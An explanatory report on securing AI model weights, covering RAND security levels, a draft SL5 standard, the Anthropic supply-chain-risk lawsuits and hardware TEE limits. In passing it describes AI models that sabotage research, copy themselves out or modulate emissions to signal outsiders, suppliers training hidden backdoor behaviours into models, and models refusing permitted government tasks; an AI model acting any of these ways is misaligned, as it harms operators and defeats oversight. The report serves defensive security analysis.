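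The number of *independent layers* also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would hold after an attacker had defeated all the others. If each of eight independent layers had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of all eight failing would be 1 in 256. That calculation doesn't hold if one person administers three of the layers, because an attacker who compromised that person could defeat all three.

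RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

One reason was that RAND knew of no AI equivalent of a *hardware security module*, a sealed device that uses a key on request and never releases it. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most valuable keys in these modules. RAND wants a version that would hold the whole AI model, answer prompts and allow limited further training, with no way to output the weights. Without one, RAND's only option at SL5 is to keep the weights on the isolated network, which makes it hard to serve customers over the internet.

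### A network inside a network

The SL5 Task Force, a project of a US non-profit, includes staff of AI companies, former security officials, data centre operators and chip suppliers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the task force's aim as giving US AI companies the option to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programmes.

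*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft overlay on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue behind the AI overlay for federal agencies. RAND's report deals only with stolen weights, but the draft is also meant to prevent sabotage and outages, and it protects research, inputs and outputs as well as weights. It describes AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a separate kind of insider, but has no controls specific to them yet.

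The design puts one isolated network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks. Staff write code and run experiments there, possibly from several sites, and every room with access to it must follow rules based on ICD 705. The *Weight Enclaves* inside it hold the most sensitive models and everything that needs direct access to their weights, including training, inference and research on how the models work internally.

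Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly, so staff have to move models between them on encrypted drives. Machines in an enclave run only code that the company has tested, signed and put on an approved list, and nobody may program on them interactively. The bribed administrator from the river example would have to get his copying program through that process, and a second person would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights. Outside the enclaves, unreviewed code may run in confined environments, which matters because Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and carry out much of the research themselves.

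Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so an attacker who finds a bug in one must still get past the other. Both devices must meet at least the third of four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. However, if both use the same cipher, a mathematical break in it would defeat both. This is more worrying now that AI models have recently found weaknesses in internet cryptography. Before those weaknesses became known, Thiergart and colleagues had already listed whether long-distance links can be secured against states at all as an open question.

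### Compared with IL6

The Task Force plans to build the full standard on IL6, the Pentagon's cloud security level for Secret data, and to publish a detailed comparison later. The main additions to IL6 are the enclaves within an already isolated network, a physical limit on how fast data can leave them, and accelerators that protect data from the servers they are installed in.

The draft also makes some existing rules stricter. Secure facilities normally need armoured or alarmed conduits only for cables that carry unencrypted secrets out of the building. The draft requires them for all enclave traffic, even when encrypted. The racks in an enclave also need shielding, in addition to the building's TEMPEST shielding, that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced model could deliberately modulate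 these signals to communicate with someone outside.

In other respects the draft falls short of what a government could do. The company's own security chief, or a site security manager, certifies its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Companies must vet staff using only the records that private employers can lawfully obtain. They also normally can't buy the NSA's certified encryptors, which meet a higher standard than the draft requires. A ministry could use the draft's design with its own inspectors, clearances and encryptors.

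### Checking what comes in

A state that plans years ahead may find it easier to tamper with a part before delivery than to break into the finished building. To counter this, the draft relies heavily on SP 800-161, NIST's supply chain guidance. The company keeps an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical their products are, assesses them continuously, and makes its main contractors impose the same requirements on their subcontractors. It examines suppliers four or five steps up the supply chain. Where possible it buys from more than one source, and where no source is acceptable, it develops the part itself.

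Staff inspect critical hardware with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before using it and periodically afterwards. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, they test a sample to check that the server can't read protected memory, that the chip's attestation is valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

Sampling works well against widespread tampering. A sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of including an altered one if one chip in every hundred has been altered, but only a 3% chance if an attacker has altered a single chip in a delivery of 10,000. Even if the sample includes an altered chip, its hidden circuit could pass all three tests and wait for a signal. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a backdoor added during manufacture could bypass every other protection, so they want chip makers to guard against tampering from the design stage onwards. The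 buyer still has to trust the maker. Having several suppliers reduces that dependence, but according to the draft, the market may not offer them.

The draft treats data as another supply that an enemy can poison. Anything from outside, including documents, code and images, must stay in a physically separate staging area until automated filters have checked it for hostile content. People then review what the filters flag. The planted sentence in the river example might well get through this check. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available filters are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries, and they ask companies to invest in research on better ones.

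### Accelerators that exclude their own host

The draft wants accelerators that remain secure even if an attacker controls everything else in the server, including the processor.

Data would arrive at such an accelerator encrypted by its sender. The accelerator would first cut off the server's access to the relevant memory, then decrypt the data and do the computation. It would encrypt the result before restoring the server's access. Each accelerator would have an identity key from the factory and use it to authenticate itself to other accelerators before exchanging data with them. The accelerators would encrypt everything they sent each other.

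Running only signed code is not quite enough for this. A model runs as many small operations, and each may be harmless by itself, but a hostile server might call approved operations in an unusual order that writes the weights somewhere it can read them. Thiergart and colleagues call this a *composition attack* and see two promising defences. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Or engineers could merge the many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of these leaks data, alone or in combination. The second method needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

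Current chips fall short of this requirement. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) to isolate memory and check code. Chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks, and current products have no defence against composition attacks. Chip makers have to build such features into the silicon, so customers can't add them later. The draft therefore tells companies to negotiate with chip makers while a chip is still being designed, but leaves open whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

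### The limit on outgoing data

The measures so far try to keep an attacker out. The limit on outgoing bandwidth is there in case they fail. The enclave's outgoing connection runs through hardware that physically cannot carry more than a set amount of data per second, so even a thief with full control of the machines inside has to wait. If the weights take up *S* bits and the connection carries *B* bits per second, copying them out takes

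*T* = *S* / *B*.

At 1 gigabit per second, an attacker can copy out a terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) in 2.2 hours, the same time it took to bring them in through the data diode. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer takes about 93 days, which gives the defenders much more time to notice it.

A thief may not need the whole file of model weights. RAND warns that a copy with only 4 bits per weight can still perform decently. Many models use only part of their weights for each token, so even a quarter of the file might be dangerous. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size.

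| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 3.2 megabits per second | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row comes from RAND's suggestion that, at SL4, outgoing data should total no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a terabyte model this averages 12.7 kilobits per second, slower than most dial-up modems of the 1990s. At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network. That is twelve times the SL4 limit for a terabyte model, but several people must review and approve each transfer, and RAND expects transfers to be rare. The draft standard leaves each company to choose a limit that fits its models and its attackers.

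The difficulty is that legitimate answers have to leave through the same connection. If a thousand users each receive 100 tokens a second, and each token takes 32 bits, the service needs

1,000 × 100 × 32 = 3.2 million bits per second.

The limit can't be lower than that, so a thief who took over the whole connection could copy a terabyte in 29 days, or the useful tenth of it in 3 days. With ten thousand such users, the thief could copy the whole terabyte in 3 days. The limit therefore protects less as the service becomes more popular, unless the model grows too.

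Encoding each token in 18 bits, which is enough for a vocabulary of 200,000, cuts the requirement to 1.8 megabits per second. To reduce the load further, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, and sending out summaries instead of full results. A company can also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, but that adds software next to the weights.

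A ministry may find the limit much easier to work within than a commercial chatbot company would. Suppose a thousand analysts each request twenty summaries a day, at 400 tokens each. Those 8 million tokens average about 3 kilobits per second, well within even the SL4 limit. But if all thousand request a summary at nine o'clock, a 12.7-kilobit-per-second connection needs 17 minutes to deliver them. A faster connection with a daily quota would avoid the queue, but it would rely on equipment to count the data correctly, whereas an attacker cannot speed up a slow cable. AI agents working around the clock could also use far more data than analysts reading summaries.

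The bandwidth limit protects only large things. A page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits, which leave in a fortieth of a second at 1 megabit per second and in 2 seconds at the SL4 rate. A ministry that worries more about its prompts than its weights would gain very little. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the same point about research ideas in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up on methods for improving models. Some of these ideas fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. The paper's main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people ever have a complete idea to give away.

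RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and cheap in practice, while others said they don't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different services in mind, since the limit works well for a very large model with few users but badly for a small model with many.

### Whether companies can manage without government powers

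Critics can point out that no AI company is close to SL5, the highest security level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days, and that no other leading developer's did either.

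Attackers much weaker than a state can also break in. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the attempt was part of a bug-hunting programme. Breaking into part of a company is much easier than copying its best model, but this attack involved three people, far fewer than a thousand.

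The Task Force accepts much of this criticism. Its first open question is whether private vetting can ever be good enough, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. The US programme of trusted chip factories is also closed to companies without a government contract. Hiring from US intelligence can't replace these government powers, although Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that companies are trying this approach.

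Supporters reply that the government should help. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility, not a business decision left to them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the Task Force is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with AI companies and aims to show how to build real ones by 2028. But the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, unless something changes, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

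The criticism applies less to a defence ministry, which has the powers that companies lack. It can investigate job candidates' backgrounds, accredit buildings and obtain the best encryptors. But it buys the same accelerators as everyone else, and its powers can't make up for features those chips don't have. Such powers also haven't always been enough. RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several US intelligence agencies.

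### What it costs in research

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or impossible. For SL3, RAND suggests a compromise in which up to 100 people may run any code on the weights, subject to an output limit, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

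The draft standard goes further, requiring each new version of the code in an enclave to be tested and signed before use. This would slow research into how models work, which usually involves trying something, looking at the result and trying again. Training would suffer as well, because a large run may spread over several sites that constantly exchange updates. If one exchange came to a terabyte, it would take 93 days over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the sites might instead exchange drives once a day, but they call this speculative and accept that training across sites may prove infeasible.

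The Task Force has two answers to the objection. First, the strictest rules apply only to models that the company has decided need SL5, and ordinary experiments can carry on outside the enclaves. Second, the Task Force doesn't ask companies to accept all the restrictions now. Companies would plan the buildings and chips early, and slow down their research only when they activated SL5.

The weakness of the second answer is that activating SL5 would slow a company down just when its models had become most valuable and its competitors were closest behind. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies are trying to improve protection without slowing development, which suggests that their employers would be reluctant to activate it. The best counterargument is that if a rival steals the model, the company loses the lead it gained by working faster,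 so a delay of a few months may be the smaller loss. But a company may well prefer the risk of theft to a certain delay.

A ministry that runs models but does not train the largest ones avoids most of this cost. Repairs and updates would still be slower, and they are often late on its networks already.

### Whether theft still matters

Even a successful defence may achieve little if a rival can get a similar model by *distillation*, which means training a new model on another model's answers, or by downloading an open model. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap with the leading models. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China's leaders seem to regard hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, along with buying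 data from brokers. If these other methods provide most of what a state wants, spending a billion dollars to steal the weights looks like poor value.

Even a short gap can matter. Open models were about seven months behind the leading models on AISI's weakly defended test network. In roughly that time, the leading models went from first completing that network to breaking into AISI's hardest one. A state that stole the newest model would have had those abilities months before it could download an open model that had them. Distillation also requires access to the model's answers, which outsiders don't have if a company uses its best model only internally. The draft standard is mainly meant for this case.

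How much a ministry gains from preventing model theft depends on which model it runs. Rivals can already download an unmodified open model, so limiting outgoing data to protect one only slows down the ministry's analysts. Preventing theft is more valuable if the ministry has trained the model further on classified documents, because rivals cannot download an equivalent.

In both cases, somebody might still alter the model to give wrong answers. Approved code, inspected parts and accelerators that exclude their own servers make that harder, so a ministry could reasonably adopt them even without the bandwidth limit. But they protect whatever weights the ministry loads, including weights that somebody poisoned before delivery.

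## The view that the model's supplier may be the adversary

The company that trains a model has a better chance to tamper with it than any thief or administrator. It can build in a fault before delivery, and it later controls what goes into the next version and whether the customer receives it. People who take this danger seriously want a ministry to judge the supplier as well as the product. In 2026 the US government applied that reasoning to Anthropic, a leading American AI company. The resulting lawsuits produced two conflicting rulings and an unusually detailed public record of what a developer can do to a model on a military network.

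### Two legal definitions

The legal term for this danger in US procurement is *supply-chain risk*, which two statutes define. 10 U.S.C. 3252, which dates from the fiscal 2011 defence act, lets the Secretary of Defense keep a supplier out of national security systems. 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law, gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power over information technology.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
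|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert the system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate the product |
| When | From design to maintenance | From design to retirement |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product or the information on it |
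| What the official must find | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Who hears about it | Committees of Congress | The supplier, who may respond, though in urgent cases only afterwards |

As a threat model, the older definition describes a hidden enemy. The Senate committee behind it worried that a globalised electronics industry would let someone slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon identified the enemy as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The supplier in the river example, who trains a model to play down reports about one brigade, fits this definition.

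The 2018 definition is wider. "Any person" includes an American company with no foreign ties. Much of the Anthropic case came to depend on the verb "manipulate", which, unlike "subvert", doesn't obviously imply hostility.

### How a contract dispute became a security case

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude was approved for IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company until March 2026.

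In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

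On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what the country needs. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that the product is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to lose. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Formal designations under both statutes followed within days.

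### The government's best case

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation while also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the Pentagon would be running a black box that a hostile party controlled and that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

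The claim about disabling Claude remotely did not hold up in the litigation, but the government has a better argument that doesn't depend on remote control. Anthropic trains some restrictions into the model, so an administrator can't turn them off in a settings file. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the company also trains Claude to follow a written constitution of general principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm. Testers can sample how a model applies such principles, but they can't list every request it will refuse.

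Suppose the forty reports on the river include intercepted calls between private citizens, and the assistant declines to summarise them because the task resembles mass surveillance. This would usually be a nuisance, but on the morning of the crossing it could lead to deaths, even if the supplier had meant well.

The government can also argue that a supplier's character matters more when its product is opaque. A buyer who can't inspect the product has to rely on the people who made it, and here those people had publicly opposed some of the customer's plans. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government in the appeal, stressed the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

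### Anthropic's best case

Anthropic responded by describing how Claude runs on classified systems. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company can't log in, change the model, shut it down or see anyone's prompts. The weights stay fixed, so the model can't "drift" by itself, which Michael had feared it might do. Updating it means training a replacement, which both the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before it goes into use.

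The ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance was only a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

Most of this evidence comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business. That would normally be a reason for caution, but the government did not contradict the declaration, despite having ample opportunity and a strong motive to do so.

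The government relied on two incidents that look weaker in the court record than in its own summary. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

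The government also changed its account of the threat. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that the threat was model poisoning and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

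### Running, updating and withdrawing

The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments because a supplier has several kinds of power over a customer, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

*Acting on a running model* means changing it or switching it off while someone is using it. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can do this at any time, and a customer who uses the model over the internet may not notice if the company substitutes another. On the evidence, Anthropic could not do this to a model on a classified network, because the network was air-gapped and the Pentagon controlled the machines even before the dispute began.

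A ministry could accidentally give the supplier back the power to disable the model. If the model runs inside a trusted execution environment and the supplier operates the key service, the server needs a key from the supplier each time it restarts, and the supplier could withhold it after the next power cut. A ministry that accepts hardware protection for the supplier's weights should therefore insist on running the key service itself or giving it to a third party that both sides trust.

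Every supplier can *shape the next update*. A hostile company could train a hidden behaviour into a new model, like the one about the brigade, and hope that it gets through testing. That could have much the same effect as a remote switch, even on an isolated network. Testing may not catch the behaviour, but the customer at least chooses when to install the new model and can keep the old one.

There was little evidence that Anthropic would commit sabotage. Its open refusal of a contract term may show that it is a difficult supplier, but a company planning sabotage would have good reason to sign whatever the Pentagon wanted and avoid attention. Those who consider Anthropic a threat can reply that resentment grows, and that a single employee who shares the company's objections might act without its approval. But an employee could do that at any AI company, and excluding Anthropic does not reduce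 the risk from its competitors' employees.

*Refusing to supply* is the power Anthropic most clearly had. It needs no technical access, and a company can use it openly. Its effect is slow, because the ministry loses the next model but the copy it already holds keeps working. The contract may forbid further use, but a lawsuit is much slower than a remote shutdown. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said AI would be totally different in three months, so it didn't matter much whether the concern was about today's Claude or the version the Pentagon would need by then. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

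### The ruling in San Francisco

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under section 3252. She held that Congress had aimed the section at covert acts and hacks, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by publicly insisting on contract terms. Many suppliers of defence software could try to slip something into an update, so that possibility did not distinguish Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining claim was that it could no longer trust the company, which Lin thought was far too broad a basis for the label.

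The procedure was also defective. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael. The law requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, and nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had done so. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which the Pentagon was always free to do.

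Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. That would be a strange message to send to a company he believed might sabotage military systems. Lin's order also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's instruction to contractors, which the government's lawyers admitted had no basis in the statute.

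### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority decided that the 2018 definition does not require a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, quotes the majority's reasoning. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks controls how the product works and declines to allow some uses, so it can fall within the definition even if it acts openly and in good faith. CCIA, which had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, fears that ordinary licence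 terms may now count as a security threat.

The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion in the restrictions built into Claude, the times they had stopped government users, and the dispute over the overseas operation. Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. The two courts also disagreed about Anthropic's constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. It also held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

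Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a product. She objected that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different threat.

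The majority's reading makes sense for availability, which is one of the things a ministry wants to protect. A commander whose assistant stops working has the same problem whatever the reason. But the supplier's motive matters a great deal when the ministry chooses a defence. If the supplier restricts the model openly, the ministry can find the restriction in the contract, test how it works in practice, and buy a second model for the tasks the first one refuses. If the supplier is hiding something, the ministry has to search the product for a fault the supplier designed to be hard to find. A definition that covers both cases gives an official more authority but less guidance on what to do.

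Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, while civilian agencies may use it, as may military contractors in work unrelated to the Pentagon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

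### What the majority made of the black box

At the May hearing, Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that, apart from the heated language and the worry about a kill switch, the Pentagon would still have a concern because the model is unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

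The same concern appears in the court's opinion. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The majority left the President and the Secretary to weigh that danger against the danger of too few constraints.

Unpredictability is a strong reason for caution about AI in weapons but a much weaker reason to exclude one supplier, because the models that replaced Claude are black boxes too. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" has promised not to object, but it can't promise that its model will never refuse a task or make a mistake. Anthropic had used the same unpredictability to argue against autonomous weapons and defend its existing restrictions, while the Pentagon used it to demand fewer restrictions.

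The government can still argue that deliberate restrictions add to a model's natural unpredictability, so removing them should make the model more predictable. That may well be true for refusals. The Pentagon could have tested this by giving Claude and its competitors the same military tasks and counting how often each refused. The risk memorandum contains no such comparison.

### Suppliers from hostile countries

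Congress usually restricts foreign suppliers by name. It banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from federal systems in 2017 and restricted the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE a year later. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and its backer High-Flyer, and bars contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The act also covers some other AI with ties to hostile countries. Officials can make exceptions, for example to study the models.

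The argument for distrusting a Chinese supplier is that the Chinese state can compel it to cooperate, so no evidence that the company has done anything wrong is needed. A 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations to assist with intelligence work, and a company told to poison an update may have little choice. This is a better reason for distrust than a dispute over contract terms, because it concerns who can give the supplier orders.

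But a ban by nationality applies equally to two different products. DeepSeek's chatbot sends prompts to servers in China, where the company can read them and change the model at will. DeepSeek's open weights, when run on an isolated American network, can't send data back to the company, and the company can't access them. The remaining danger is tampering before release, which is a risk with any supplier. Still, the Pentagon has acceptable alternatives, so excluding the weights is easier than proving them safe.

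The ban is also difficult to enforce further down the supply chain. An American contractor might take a Chinese open model, train it further, and sell the result under its own name. The product might then pass through several companies before it reached a ministry, and nobody could tell from the label that the weights came from China. Buyers would have to demand a record of each model's origins and find a way to check it.

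For most of the world's defence ministries, the leading American AI companies are foreign suppliers too. Their governments may trust the US today but still worry about depending on it. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. An ally that runs its own copy of an American model couldn't lose access to it this suddenly, but the US government could block the next version.

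### Leaving a supplier

The Pentagon's experience shows that even a very large customer with alternatives available can need more than six months to change models. In March its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* reported at about that time that Claude was deeply embedded in military work, even though OpenAI had already won a deal to put its models on classified systems. The move was still unfinished in September.

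Much of that time probably goes into the work around the model. Staff write instructions to suit how one model behaves, engineers connect it to databases, and testers gather evidence about where it fails. Replacing the model invalidates much of this work. Some contractors had also built Claude into their own products, or used it to write them. A ministry that wants to leave a supplier therefore needs to know where the supplier's model is used, including inside products bought from other companies.

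The usual remedies help with different powers.

| Remedy | Acting on a running model | Shaping the next update | Refusing to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Limits the damage to one of them | Lets staff compare answers, but adds companies that could tamper | Good, unless they all refuse the same thing |
| Weights in escrow | No help until the release of the weights | Preserves an older version to go back to | Good for a while, then the model ages |
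| A copy that the government runs | Removes the power, unless the supplier holds the keys | Lets the ministry decide when to update | The current model keeps working |

Having several suppliers protects against withdrawal better than it protects against sabotage. Suppose each supplier has, independently, a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year. The chance that three all withdraw is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose instead that each has a 5% chance of delivering a poisoned model. The chance that at least one of the three does so is

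1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

Comparing the three models' answers could expose the bad one, but only if staff give all three the same question, which triples the computing needed.

It is also optimistic to assume that suppliers would decide to withdraw independently of one another. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Their employers had not taken the same position, but if one company's staff object to a use of AI, another's may well object too.

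*Escrow* means a neutral third party holds a copy of the weights and releases it under agreed conditions, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Buyers of ordinary software have long used it for source code. For a model, the package must also include its serving software and instructions for running it on the ministry's own hardware. The release conditions are the difficult part. Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude with two restrictions, and the Pentagon wanted none, so a contract that released the weights "if the supplier refuses service" would have started another lawsuit. The supplier may also object that a second copy gives thieves a second target.

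A copy that the government runs on its own machines is the most complete of the three, and the Pentagon more or less had one. It removed the danger Michael first described, that a company would shut down its model during a battle. But it does not give the ministry the people who could build a successor. The Defense Production Act does not solve that problem well either. The government could perhaps use it to force a company to deliver a new model, but it would then depend on unwilling engineers to train the model honestly, and it would have given them a motive for the sabotage it feared.

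## Whether hardware protection survives physical access and side channels

Confidential inference is meant to let a supplier put its weights in a customer's building without trusting the customer. NVIDIA offers suppliers a design for running proprietary models on machines that the customer controls, with the weights readable only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). But the customer or its technicians can open the server, unplug parts and attach equipment. Chip makers sell TEEs as protection against a hostile operator, but they don't promise that the protection will withstand physical tampering by that operator.

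### What the chip makers exclude

Intel's server processors encrypt a TEE's memory, but Intel (2025) acknowledges that this gives only limited secrecy and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Such an attacker might alter data, or restore an old copy, without the chip detecting it. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope" for SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists "side channels, or physical attack" among the things its confidential computing doesn't protect against.

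NVIDIA once made a broader promise, writing in an older developer post that a TEE blocks even "anyone with physical access to the servers". In August 2025, its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) separated "basic" physical attacks, which the design was meant to stop, from "sophisticated" ones, which it was not. The paper classed listening devices on the memory bus as basic. That bus belongs to the CPU, which Intel or AMD makes, and by the end of October researchers had used such a device to defeat both companies' protection.

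Intel deliberately traded stronger memory encryption for the ability to protect more memory, which created the weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte. A large language model would not fit in 512 megabytes, so the customers who most want confidential inference need the version with weaker encryption.

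### Listening on the memory bus

A processor keeps most of its data on separate memory modules, which it reads and writes over a set of wires called the memory bus. The attacks of 2025 all used an *interposer*, a small device that sits between a module and its slot. Everything on the bus is encrypted, so an interposer alone reveals very little, but the attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt the data.

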